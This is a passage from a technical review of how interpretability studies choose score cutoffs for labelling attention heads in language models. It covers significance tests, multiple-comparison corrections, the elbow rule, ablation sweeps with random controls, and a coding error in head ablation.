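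Bayram also varies the number of heads while keeping the score fixed, which amounts to a top-k sweep. Zeroing the slow dimensions in Mistral's top 30 retrieval heads, ranked by the first score, lowers recall by 0.005. Doing so in the top 60 lowers it by 0.225, and in all 97 by 0.69. In Qwen2.5-14B, the drop is 0.045 with 30 heads, 0.585 with 51 and 0.975 with all 101. A researcher who stopped at the top 30 would have concluded that these dimensions hardly matter in either model.

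Bayram fixed another of the preprint's cutoffs before seeing the results, which ruled out tuning it to them, but the ratio it applied to was a poor measure of specificity. To check that zeroing the slow dimensions damages retrieval in particular, Bayram divides the relative rise in prediction error on ordinary text by the relative drop in recall, and counts any ratio below 0.33 as specific to retrieval. Qwen2.5-7B passes even though its error on ordinary text rises by about 10%, because its recall drops so far. Bayram recognises the problem and says only that the effect in Qwen is mainly about retrieval.

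### Does the score matter more than the cutoff?

Published sweeps have found different results for the set of heads and for the statistic computed from it. In Qwen2.5-7B, 86% of the 784 heads have a retrieval score of exactly zero by the first method, so no positive cutoff can label more than about 110 heads. Lowering the cutoff from 0.1 to almost zero would keep all 59 heads in the default set, so the overlap with that set would be at least 59/110, or about 0.54. Changing the scoring method reduced the overlap to 0.22. Raising the cutoff would reduce it that far only if about 13 of the 59 heads remained. The comparison is approximate because the figures come from separate runs, but the gap is large.

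Raising the cutoff removes the lowest-scoring heads first, but switching to a different score can remove even the heads that ranked highest under the old one.

For the size of the effect, the cutoff mattered more:

| Model | d across cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.3 | d with the first score | d with the copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.22 to 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.56 to −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.62 |

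The last two columns come from a smaller test of 30 samples of 1,024 tokens, which is why the first score gives 0.28 for OLMo here and 0.50 in the main experiment. This difference is larger than the effect of changing the score, so the choice of test texts is also worth sweeping.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the choice of score affects the conclusion more than the choice of cutoff. Besides their own scores, they try an older method that ranks heads by how much they raise the logits of the labels. With the top 3% of heads by this method, removing the supposed task-learning heads no longer reduces the model to guessing among the valid labels. The older method's lists of task-recognition and task-learning heads largely overlap, so the separation between the two disappears. Moving the cutoff from the top 1% to the top 10% had left that separation intact.

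Yang and colleagues also test the new scores on prompts in which every example has the wrong label. This test matters because preferring the scores only for producing the expected separation would be circular. If the task-learning heads pick up the relation between sentences and labels, they should push the model toward wrong answers on these prompts. Removing them did raise accuracy, while removing the task-recognition heads still brought it close to zero.

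## Can statistics set the cutoff?

A statistical test can account for variation between inputs, but someone still has to choose the cutoff. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) object to labelling heads by their average score because a few unusual inputs can inflate an average. They instead label a head only if its score is reliably above a chosen cutoff, τ.

### The sieve bias score

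Pande and colleagues study BERT, an early Google language model whose 144 heads can attend to both earlier and later tokens. For each pattern, they define a "sieve" S, the set of tokens that a matching head should attend to from the current token t. The sieve for a local head is the five tokens centred on t, for a syntactic head the words grammatically related to t, and for a block head every token in the same sentence.

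The sieve bias score is the head's average attention to the sieve, divided by its average attention to all the tokens in the input I:

β = [Σ a(t, j) over j in S / |S|] / [Σ a(t, j) over j in I / |I|]

Here |S| and |I| are the numbers of tokens in the sieve and in the input. Attention weights sum to one, so the formula reduces to

β = A × |I| / |S|

where A is the total attention on the sieve. Uniform attention gives a score of 1. With a single target, this is almost the formula that *Spectral Probe-Circuits* prints for selectivity.

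Pande and colleagues use τ = 3 for every pattern and describe the threshold as "interpretable and consistent across functional roles". But the attention a head needs in order to pass depends on the size of the sieve. In an input of 50 tokens:

| Sieve | Tokens in the sieve | Attention needed for β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One related word | 1 | 0.06 |
| Local | 5 | 0.30 |
| One of two equal sentences | 25 | 1.50 |

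The last value is impossible because a sieve that covers half the input can't score above 2, even if the head gives it all its attention. Yet Pande and colleagues report block heads on a task whose inputs are pairs of possible paraphrases, which tend to be about the same length. They may have counted the blank tokens that pad short inputs to a standard length, but they don't say so.

### What the test decides

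Pande and colleagues compute β on 1,000 inputs. The null hypothesis is that the head's mean score over all possible inputs is at most τ. If m is the mean of the n measured scores and s their standard deviation, the test statistic is

z = (m − τ) / (s/√n)

They reject the null hypothesis, and give the head the label, if the p-value is below 0.05. That happens when z is above 1.645, or equivalently when

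m > τ + 1.645 × s/√n

With τ = 3, s = 2 and n = 1,000, the head needs a mean of about 3.10 to pass. The test is therefore a fixed cutoff plus a safety margin, which is wider for heads whose scores vary more. The margin can change the result for heads near the cutoff. Pande and colleagues plot one that fails the test even though its average reaches 3.

The test is still sensitive to outliers because it tests the mean. Suppose a head scores 40 on a tenth of the inputs and 1 on the rest. Its mean is 4.9, with a standard error of about 0.37, so the head easily passes at τ = 3 even though it shows no preference on 90% of the inputs.

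Pande and colleagues set the cutoff at 3 by taking the mean sieve bias score across all heads and patterns, about 2.8, and rounding it up to the next integer. If the mean had been 3.1, the same rule would have given 4. The mean also depends on which patterns are on the list, since adding one that few heads follow would lower it.

Their second justification is that the test gives clear results at τ = 3, with only 1.8% of the p-values between 0.05 and 0.95. But a p-value falls in that range only when the head's mean is within 1.645 standard errors of τ, and with 1,000 inputs the standard errors are small. Most other values of τ would probably give clear results too, unless many heads scored close to them. The 1.8% is a useful measure of how crowded the scores are around 3, but it is little evidence of whether 3 is the right standard.

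The cutoff is easy to meet. Averaged over the four tasks Pande and colleagues use, 73% of heads count as delimiter heads, which attend to the marker tokens at the start of the input and between sentences. Only about 9% of heads get no label.

### A noise floor

Another approach is to measure how high a head scores by chance. Xu replaces the induction target with a random ordinary token, drawn 500 times for each model, and sets the noise floor at the 99th percentile of the resulting selectivities.

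| Model | Share of heads above the floor | Heads above the floor | Heads at 50× or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 18.1% | 26 | – |
| Pythia 410M | 18.5% | 71 | 11 |
| Pythia 1B | 25.8% | 33 | 3 |
| OLMo 1B | 4.7% | 12 | 3 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 27.3% | 70 | 4 |

If no head in Pythia 410M favoured the induction target, about four of its 384 heads (1%) would exceed the floor by chance. Since 71 heads exceed it, most of those 71 probably favour the target.

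They may favour it only slightly, though, because the floor is below 2×. With 256 tokens, a head with a selectivity of 2× gives the target less than 1% of its attention. Such a head could also favour the target without doing induction, because comparison with a random target controls for chance but not for related patterns. For example, a head that attends mainly to the earlier copy of the current token, and a little to that copy's neighbours, would give the induction target more attention than a random token gets.

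Even a score far above chance can mislead. Balogh relabelled L3H0 in GPT-2 small after a further control, even though the head had a p-value below 10⁻²⁰ for attending more to repeated words than to the baseline.

A researcher could instead take the null scores from an untrained model, but these scores depend on the architecture. Pande and colleagues write that a randomly initialised head attends roughly equally to all tokens, which would give a sieve bias score of 1. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026), an unreviewed, single-author preprint, points out that Google's Gemma 4 31B omits the usual scaling step before it computes attention weights. An untrained version of that model therefore puts nearly all of each head's attention on one token. A noise floor taken from it would reflect the missing scaling step as well as chance.

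### More data, smaller effects

A test against chance also has a problem that gets worse as the experiment gets better. If the null hypothesis is that a head has no preference (β is at most 1), the smallest significant mean falls as the number of inputs rises. With a standard deviation of 2:

| Number of inputs | Smallest significant mean |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 1.03 |
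| 1,000,000 | 1.003 |

A head with a true mean of 1.05 would usually fail the test with 1,000 inputs and pass with 10,000. The number of significant heads in a model therefore depends on how much text the researcher ran, and with enough text, every head with even a slight preference for the target would count as significant.

Testing against τ = 3 avoids this, because the smallest significant mean falls towards 3 as the data grow, but no lower. With unlimited data, though, the test gives the same labels as a plain cutoff of 3, so statistics don't help choose the cutoff.

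Averaging each random target's score over more sequences would bring the null scores closer together and lower Xu's noise floor towards 1×. Drawing more random targets would give a more precise estimate of the 99th percentile but wouldn't systematically lower it. Xu doesn't say how many sequences each score is averaged over.

### Testing every head at once

With a p-value limit of 0.05, a test of 144 heads would produce about seven false positives if none of them had the property. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. Balogh uses it for GPT-2 small:

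0.05/144 ≈ 0.00035

For a one-tailed z-test, correcting for 144 tests raises the required margin from 1.645 standard errors to about 3.39. In a model with 1,024 heads, the margin would be about 3.90. In the earlier example, with τ = 3, a standard deviation of 2 and 1,000 inputs, correcting for 144 tests raises the required mean from 3.10 to 3.21. Changing τ to 2 or 4 would shift the required mean much more.

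False-discovery-rate control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass, instead of the chance of having any. The usual procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p(k) ≤ (k/m) × 0.05

The k heads with the smallest p-values then pass. Here is an invented case with five heads:

| Head | p-value | False-discovery limit | Bonferroni limit |
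|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| E | 0.600 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Four heads pass without any correction, three with false-discovery-rate control and one with Bonferroni.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, use false-discovery-rate control to look for heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word. In "marinated lamb", such a head would attend from "lamb" to "marinated". In their main dataset, the clue always comes right before the ambiguous word, so an ordinary previous-token head would score well too. They therefore subtract each head's average attention to the preceding token and run a one-tailed paired t-test on the difference. They test every head at every checkpoint (a saved stage of training) and correct across all the tests together. For Pythia 410M, 384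 heads at 20 checkpoints make 7,680 tests, and 11 heads remain significant after the correction.

When the usual procedure corrects across checkpoints, whether a head passes depends on the other p-values in the batch. Checkpoints from very early in training, when few heads have learned anything, add large p-values and make the limit stricter for the other checkpoints. A head in the finished model could therefore gain or lose its label depending on how many early checkpoints the developers saved.

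Rivière and Trott also tested whether the significant heads do what the label suggests. In Pythia 14M, a much smaller model, heads 1 and 2 in layer 3 passed the t-test during training, but only head 2 still passed at the end. They then put a phrase between the clue and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 2 now attended mainly to "of", while head 1 still attended to the clue. So the head that passed in the finished model was mostly tracking the preceding token, and was worse at finding the clue than the head that no longer passed.

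For Pythia 410M, the researchers combined five measures, including the t-statistic, into an index and selected the six highest-scoring heads for ablation. They therefore made the final selection with a top-k rule and chose k themselves.

### Allowing for the choice of score and cutoff

Correcting for the number of heads doesn't account for a researcher trying several scores and cutoffs and reporting the best combination. A permutation test can account for this by shuffling the scores among the heads many times and picking the best combination for each shuffle in the same way.

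Bektursun does this for the 192 heads in six layers of Gemma 4 31B. The preprint first scores each head on how strongly it attends to tokens that match the current word in 95 English sentences. The cutoff is 1.5 times the average over these layers, and 38 heads exceed it. Bektursun then adapts the layers to four tasks that don't involve language, such as copying strings of bits, and finds the one or two heads whose removal does the most damage on each task. Four of those heads are also among the 38. If the two lists were unrelated, the chance that four given heads would all be among the 38 is

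C(38, 4)/C(192, 4) ≈ 0.0013

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The preprint describes the 1.5× cutoff as set in advance, but still checks how much freedom to choose would matter. It shuffles the scores 10,000 times under four sets of assumptions:

| What the researcher could choose | p-value |
|---|---|
| Nothing: one score, k = 38 | 0.0013 |
| The best of three scores, k = 38 | 0.0013 |
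| One score, the best of k = 30, 38 or 50 | 0.0037 |
| The best of three scores and three values of k | 0.0133 |

The three scores are for matching words, induction and the previous token. Allowing all the choices makes the p-value ten times as large, but it stays below 0.05.

Most of these figures are easy to check. Any head in the top 30 is also in the top 50, so choosing k freely is the same as using k = 50. The exact probability at k = 50 is 0.0042, close to the reported 0.0037. Three independent scores would roughly triple it to 0.0126, close to the reported 0.0133. By the same reasoning, the second row should be about 0.004 instead of 0.0013. Perhaps Bektursun gave each head the highest of its three scores in that row and ranked the heads only once, which would leave the p-value unchanged.

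The test leaves out another choice. The ablations picked out five heads, not four, and the fifth ranks only 114th for matching words. Bektursun gives a separate p-value of 0.006 for getting at least four of the five, with one score and k = 38. Allowing for the fifth head and the free choice of score and k together gives

1 − (1 − 0.0169)³ ≈ 0.05

where 0.0169 is the chance that at least four of five random heads are in the top 50. This treats the three scores as independent, so it is only approximate, but it makes the result borderline. The preprint also scored the heads on eight patterns in all, and its permutation test covers only the three most common.

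These p-values concern the overlap between two lists. That overlap could be real with a cutoff of 1.2× or 2×, so the p-values don't show whether 1.5× is the right cutoff.

Permutation tests can also be circular. Balogh compared the four most selective heads in GPT-2 small with 10,000 random groups of four, and no random group had as high an average selectivity. But Balogh had picked those four because they scored highest, so a random group could match their average only by being the same four heads, which has a chance of about one in 17 million. The top four heads in any model would pass this test, even if they scored barely above the rest.

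### The elbow rule

The elbow rule takes the cutoff from the shape of the score curve. It sorts the scores from highest to lowest, plots them against rank, and draws a straight line from the first point to the last. The cutoff is the score that lies farthest from the line. With scores s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the distance at rank k is

d(k) = |n(s₀ − sₖ) − k(s₀ − sₙ)| / √(n² + (s₀ − sₙ)²)

The denominator is the same at every rank, so the vertical gap between the score and the line identifies the same head.

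Here are 11 invented scores, each 0.8 times the one before:

| Rank | Score | Height of the line | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.911 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.821 | 0.181 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.732 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.410 | 0.643 | 0.233 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.554 | 0.226 |
| 6 | 0.262 | 0.464 | 0.202 |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.375 | 0.165 |
| 8 | 0.168 | 0.286 | 0.118 |
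| 9 | 0.134 | 0.197 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.000 |

The rule puts the cutoff at 0.410 and labels five heads, but the scores show no break there, since each score in the list is 0.8 times the one before it. Any curve that isn't perfectly straight has a point farthest from the line, so the rule returns a cutoff whether or not the heads fall into groups.

That point also depends on the low scores. If the list continues in the same way for another ten heads, the cutoff falls from 0.410 to 0.210 and the rule labels eight heads, even though the original scores stay the same.

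The elbow rule can miss even an obvious gap. The ten highest induction scores that Yamagiwa and colleagues list for GPT-2 small have such a gap between 0.849 and 0.474. Applied to those ten scores, the rule puts the cutoff at 0.914, which splits the top group by excluding the head at 0.849. The rule would give a different cutoff if applied to all 144 heads, because the line would end at a much lower score.

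Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind What Matters for Reasoning*, a preprint on models that take both images and text, use the elbow rule to decide which heads to train. They score each head on how strongly it responds to the image and how well its attention fits the relevant part, use the rule to set a cutoff for each score, and keep the heads that pass both cutoffs. They write that this ensures the selected heads are "statistically significant outliers". The rule can't ensure that, because it uses no null hypothesis and no measure of how much the scores vary.

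| Model | Selected heads | Total heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 69 | 448 | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35 | 1,152 | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 37 | 256 | 14.5% |

The elbow rule tends to select a minority of heads whenever scores fall steeply and then level off, and requiring heads to pass on two scores makes that minority smaller. The small shares may therefore result partly from the selection method, though Deng and colleagues take them as a sign that only a few heads connect the text to the image. The shares also depend on which heads were candidates. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the heads they list are all in the later layers, and their best-performing variant considers only layers 17 to 28. If the 69 heads all came from those layers, they are 36% of the 192 candidates.

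The selected heads do seem useful, since training on them gave results 3.9 points better on average than training on random heads from the same layers. This supports using the scores to rank heads, but testing the cutoff would require a comparison with a slightly longer or shorter list, which Deng and colleagues do not report.

Xu also ranks heads by how varied their outputs are during training and looks for an elbow in the ranking. The elbow comes after 30 of 144 heads in GPT-2 124M, 23 of 144 in Pythia 160M and 70 of 384 in Pythia 410M, which is between 16% and 21% of the heads. Xu recommends it as a cutoff that nobody has to choose by hand. But the similar percentages don't show that each model has a separate group of specialised heads, because smooth curves with the same shape would also have their elbows at the same percentage.

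## Can ablation show where the cutoff belongs?

Researchers can use ablation to set the cutoff by what heads contribute to a behaviour, not just by how they score. They lower the cutoff in steps, remove every head above it at each step, and measure how well the model still performs the behaviour. Performance should keep falling while the newly included heads contribute something, then level off, and the cutoff belongs at the point where it levels off.

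*Spectral Probe-Circuits* got its 50× default for induction this way, from Pythia 410M. Xu then ran a similar sweep on three larger models. On each of the 2,000 test sequences, the model is right if its top prediction is B, the token that followed the first A. The table shows the share of correct answers after removing every head above the cutoff:

| Model | Intact | 100× | 50× | 30× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
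| Pythia 410M | 3.7% | 0.10% | 0% | – | – |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | – | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | about 0.05% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The damage from ablation levels off at a different cutoff in each model. Lowering the cutoff below 100× does no further damage to OLMo 1B, and lowering it below 50× does none to OLMoE, but Pythia 1B keeps losing answers down to 10×. Xu keeps 50× as a common default because ablating the heads it selects produces at least 94% of the possible drop in all three larger models. That is a reasonable compromise, but it involves a second cutoff for how much of the drop is enough. Someone who wanted 98% would have to use 30× for Pythia 1B, which doubles the number of induction heads.

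### A handful of correct answers

The percentages look more precise than they are. With 2,000 sequences, each correct answer adds 0.05 percentage points. Pythia 410M goes from 74 correct answers to two at 100× and none at 50×, so the evidence for preferring 50× to 100× is a difference of two answers. A model that gets none of 2,000 right could still have a true accuracy as high as about 0.18% (the upper end of a 95% interval), which is more than the 0.10% measured at 100×.

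OLMo 1B gives only 20 correct answers when intact and one after ablation. One correct answer is consistent with a true accuracy of up to about 0.28%, more than a quarter of the intact model's accuracy. The two heads above 100× may account for nearly all of OLMo's induction, as Xu concludes, or other heads may contribute a fair amount that this test is too small to detect.

More sequences would reduce the noise, but accuracy still couldn't fall below zero. The curve has to flatten once the model gets almost everything wrong, whether or not the remaining heads contribute. Accuracy also depends only on whether B is the top prediction. If removing three heads pushes B into second place, removing eight more might push it down to thousandth without changing the score.

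*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026), a single-author preprint from October, shows how to avoid this problem. GPT-2 small gets none of 200 simple additions right, so its accuracy can't fall any further. But the average log-probability it gives the correct answer is −7.44 (95% interval −7.53 to −7.35), which can still fall. The same measure helps when a model gets nearly everything right, since removing a head can make the model much less confident without changing its top prediction. Xu lists the logit of B among the measures to record, but reports the sweep only as accuracy.

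### What happens when random heads go

Removing any group of heads may harm a model, so an ablation needs a control. Xu removes the same number of heads, chosen at random from the other heads in the same layers. At 50×, this leaves Pythia 1B at 4.40% and raises OLMo 1B to 2.20%, which suggests that the induction heads in those models matter more than the other heads in their layers.

The control is weaker for OLMoE. Removing four random heads cuts its accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%, nearly three quarters of the drop from removing the four induction heads. Xu suggests that the layers in question contain many other heads with some role in induction. These can enter the control group because they fall below the cutoff. A test on ordinary text gives better evidence that the four heads matter, since removing them had 7.5 times as much effect on accuracy as removing random ones, but it doesn't show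 that they are the only induction heads.

All of these controls come from a single random draw. Xu checked how much the draw matters by repeating the control for the heads above 10×, which means removing 11 heads in Pythia 1B:

| Model | Intact | Original draw | Mean of eight more | Range of those eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
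| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

Removing one set of 11 random heads from Pythia 1B raised its accuracy about ninefold, from 4.05% to 36.05%, while removing another set cut it by more than 80%. Xu ran three more experiments to explain the increase and found no consistent mechanism. The result undermines the sweep's starting point as well as the control. If removing a few heads can raise accuracy that much, then 4.05% doesn't measure how much induction the model is capable of, and "94% of the drop" is a share of a rather arbitrary total.

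Xu recommends at least five random draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and a single draw otherwise. But one draw can't show whether its result is typical. The 4.40% for Pythia 1B at 50× looks harmless, but a lucky draw from a distribution as wide as the one in the table could look harmless too. A sweep needs several random draws at every cutoff to look for the point where ablating the matching heads stops doing more damage than ablating random ones.

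### Two cutoffs for retrieval heads

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, had a practical reason to choose a cutoff by ablation. Their method, RetMask, has a model answer the same requests twice, once intact and once with its retrieval heads switched off, and trains it to prefer the intact answers. The two answers hardly differ if too few heads are off, but if too many are off, the ablated model produces gibberish that is of little use for training.

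To find the range in between, they switched off increasing numbers of the highest-scoring heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Performance was about 0.53 for the intact model, declined but held up reasonably well with 30 to 50 heads off, and fell below 0.1 with more than 60 off. They kept the conventional retrieval-score cutoff of 0.1 because it corresponds to 40 heads.

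This is almost the reverse of Xu's rule. Ma and Okazaki stop once performance has dropped noticeably, deliberately before it reaches its lowest level. Their task also has little to do with finding a passage in a long text, so the collapse beyond 60 heads can't show that the sixtieth head is the last retrieval head. Sixty heads may only be the point at which the model stops working properly.

They also compared cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.10 by training each model both ways and testing it on HELMET, a benchmark for long texts:

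| Model | Before training | Cutoff 0.05 | Cutoff 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.88 | 45.92 | 46.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.62 | 41.82 | 40.78 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 22.98 | 23.56 | 23.03 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 31.89 | 32.40 | 31.40 |

Llama does better with a cutoff of 0.10, and the other three models do better with 0.05. The gaps range from about half a point to one point, and each figure comes from one training run, so a repeat could well reverse some of them. Part of the benefit doesn't depend on retrieval heads. In the main experiment, RetMask raised Llama's score on the longest texts by 2.28 points, while switching off the same number of other heads raised it by 0.79.

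Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, a preprint from May, looked for retrieval heads in models that read both text and images. Their score is the attention that the words of a question pay to the passage or picture containing the answer, minus the attention paid there when the question is just "N/A". They switched off the top-scoring heads for images in Qwen3-VL-8B and tested it on questions about long documents:

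| Heads switched off | Answers that repeat endlessly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1.04% | 23.31% |
| Top 5% | 6.35% | 9.99% |
| Top 10% | 28.41% | 3.33% |

Li and colleagues choose the top 5%, which is 58 heads. They argue that ablating only the top 1% leaves too much retrieval intact, and that the top 10% includes some heads with other functions, as the repetition suggests. They also cite the share of retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues reported, so the ablation supports a figure they already had in mind.

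Accuracy is still falling when the top 10% of heads are switched off, so a cutoff placed where the damage levels off would be higher than 5%. Repetition explains only part of the fall. If none of the repetitive answers counts as correct, accuracy among the remaining answers is about 10.7% with the top 5% switched off and 4.7% with the top 10%. The heads added between 5% and 10% therefore seem to matter even when the model still writes coherently. They may help with retrieval, or switching them off may do general damage too mild to cause repetition.

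Li and colleagues' controls show how much general damage switching off heads can do. On a task of finding an image hidden in a long document, the intact model is right 55% of the time. Switching off 58 random heads lowers this to 35.7%. Choosing the 58 random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads lowers it to 22.84%, and switching off the retrieval heads themselves lowers it to zero. More than half of the drop to zero would therefore have occurred with other heads from those layers. Li and colleagues don't report matching controls for the top 1% and top 10%, which would be needed to separate the loss of retrieval from general damage at each cutoff.

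A more selective intervention reduces this worry. Li and colleagues left the 58 heads running but blocked the paths that carry information from the evidence to the question and the answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 20.62% for hidden text and from 55% to zero for hidden images. The heads seem to carry the evidence, but the experiment works only when the researcher knows where the evidence is, and it used a fixed set of 58 heads.

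Another of their results shows that ablation can eliminate a behaviour without identifying one correct set of heads. The top 5% of heads for images changes with document length, and across six models the lists from short and long documents share only 60% of their heads on average. Yet in Qwen3-VL-8B, switching off the heads on either list reduces image retrieval to zero on documents of the other length.

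### Heads that can go without harm

Some labels describe what happens when a head is removed. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how many heads a model can do without. Earlier work had called a head dormant if it gave most of its attention to the first token. They compare that definition with 11 others, based on how concentrated the attention is, how large the value vectors are, or how large the head's output is. Half of the 12 definitions use a score relative to the average for the head's layer.

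For each score, they try seven cutoffs, chosen to select between 0% and about 30% of a model's heads. At each cutoff, they set the selected heads' outputs to zero while the model answers MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The selection can change with every question. They then record the largest share of heads they can remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's:

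| Model | First-token attention | Best of the other 11 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01% | 10.97% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The last column has an advantage because it uses whichever of 11 scores works best for each model. But one score, the size of a head's output relative to its layer, ranks first for eight of the 14 models and in the top three for 13, so the improvement isn't just from picking the best of 11.

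Ablation is better suited to testing whether a head is inactive than whether it performs induction, because "inactive" here means that the model can lose the head without harm. Ablation also shows that an attention pattern may reveal little about whether a head is inactive. With their cutoff of 0.3, Gu and colleagues counted 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B as sink heads on natural text. If all of those were inactive, far more than 8.56% of the heads in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B should be removable.

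The calibration still depends on the 1% limit, and the resulting shares of inactive heads seem sensitive to it. Measured by first-token attention, the share is more than eight times as large in Llama-3.1-8B as in its instruction-tuned version, even though Sandoval-Segura and colleagues find that instruction tuning hardly changes the distribution of scores. With only seven cutoffs and a sharp limit, a small difference in accuracy can determine whether a much larger group of heads qualifies.

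A cutoff calibrated on one test may also fail on another. To select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct by first-token attention, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a cutoff of 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande (a test of working out what a sentence refers to) and 0.265 on PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning). The selected heads were mostly in later layers for MMLU, but many were in early layers for PIQA. When they used relative output size instead, the three cutoffs were between 0.435 and 0.473.

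### Heads that matter without matching

For induction heads, the label describes where a head attends and what it copies. A head can fit that description and be dispensable because others do the same work. Xu's small model TS-51M provides an example, with four first-layer heads that find the code word the model has to recall:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| L0H3 | 83.1% |
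| L0H6 | 80.7% |
| L0H14 | 77.2% |
| L0H15 | 59.6% |
| All four | 15.1% |

The losses from removing each head separately add up to 36.6 points, but the loss from removing them together is 69.2. L0H3 would look irrelevant if judged alone. Removing heads cumulatively, as in the sweep, partly solves this problem, but the remaining heads can still compensate for the removed ones. Ma and Okazaki think this is why RetMask helps Qwen3-8B less than Llama, since Qwen's retrieval scores are spread over more heads.

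The order of removal matters too. The sweep always removes the most selective heads first, so it tests weaker heads only after removing the strongest. In OLMo 1B, removing the third induction head makes no visible difference once the top two are gone. It might make a difference if that head were removed first, or if it were the only one left.

The opposite problem comes from heads that matter without matching, such as the previous-token heads that induction heads rely on. Xu removed the previous-token circuit in each of the three larger models, eight or nine heads, and reran the induction test:

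| Model | Intact | Without the induction circuit (50×) | Without the previous-token circuit (100×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% | 0% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% | 0% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0% | 0.30% |

In Pythia 1B, the induction and previous-token circuits have no heads in common, and removing the previous-token heads damages induction slightly more than removing the induction heads does. If the effect on induction decided the label, the previous-token heads would count as induction heads too. Xu lists the same random-control figures for this experiment as for the induction circuits, although the previous-token circuits are larger and mostly in earlier layers. Xu presumably reused the figures, in which case the previous-token result has no matched control.

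Huang's results show that the heads whose removal most harms performance can differ from those with the highest pattern scores. GPT-2 small correctly completes a repeated list of four words 99.5% of the time. Using half of the examples, Huang removed each of the 144 heads in turn and picked the five whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the right word, then tested those five on the other half. None of the five (L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0) is among the five heads with the highest induction scores in the list from Yamagiwa and colleagues. Three are in the first layer, and induction needs information from an earlier layer.

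On the second half of the examples, removing one of these five heads lowers the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop for 1,000 random sets of five is 0.029, or 0.051 for sets from the same layers, and no random set matched the chosen one. But removing the five heads also hurts the model's arithmetic. It hurts copying more, by 0.139, but a random set would show a difference that large about 8% of the time. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples of each task instead of 200, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the chance rose to 27%. The heads may be important for everything the model does.

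### What counts as removing a head

Huang also found that a small programming error can change which heads appear to matter. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers, z₁ to z₁₂. The model multiplies each head's numbers by a matrix of its own and adds up the results:

output = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W₁₂z₁₂

Setting z₃ to zero before this step removes head 3. The output's 768 numbers also divide into 12 blocks of 64, but these blocks don't correspond to heads, because each output number is a sum over all 12 heads. Setting the third block to zero would therefore delete part of every head's contribution and leave the rest of head 3's in place.

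Huang found this mistake in existing code and ran the faulty and correct versions on the same heads and examples. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again did not overlap. A sweep with the faulty version would still produce a curve, and perhaps a plateau, and a reader couldn't tell from the numbers that they didn't measure the effects of individual heads. Xu and Ma and Okazaki both describe the correct version.

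Ablation methods can give different results even when each is done correctly. Li and colleagues found that switching off retrieval heads only while the model writes its answer does much less damage than switching them off while it reads the document too. Setting a head's output to zero can also put the model in a state that never occurred in training. A head that writes nearly the same thing at every position may contribute a constant that later layers rely on. Zeroing the head removes that constant, while replacing its output with its average would keep it. Huang calls this replacement a natural check but didn't run it.

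## What can be reported without a cutoff?

Without a cutoff, researchers can publish every head's score, summarise all the scores in one number, compare rankings, or show how a model's behaviour changes as they remove more and more heads. Each of these methods involves some other choice.

### Showing every head

Neel Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* has one heatmap for each of about 40 open models. Each cell represents a head, with layers on the horizontal axis and head numbers on the vertical axis. The colour shows the head's induction score on repeated random tokens. A reader can see which layers contain the high scores, and whether a model has a few very high scores or many moderate ones. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a cell's vertical position has no meaning.

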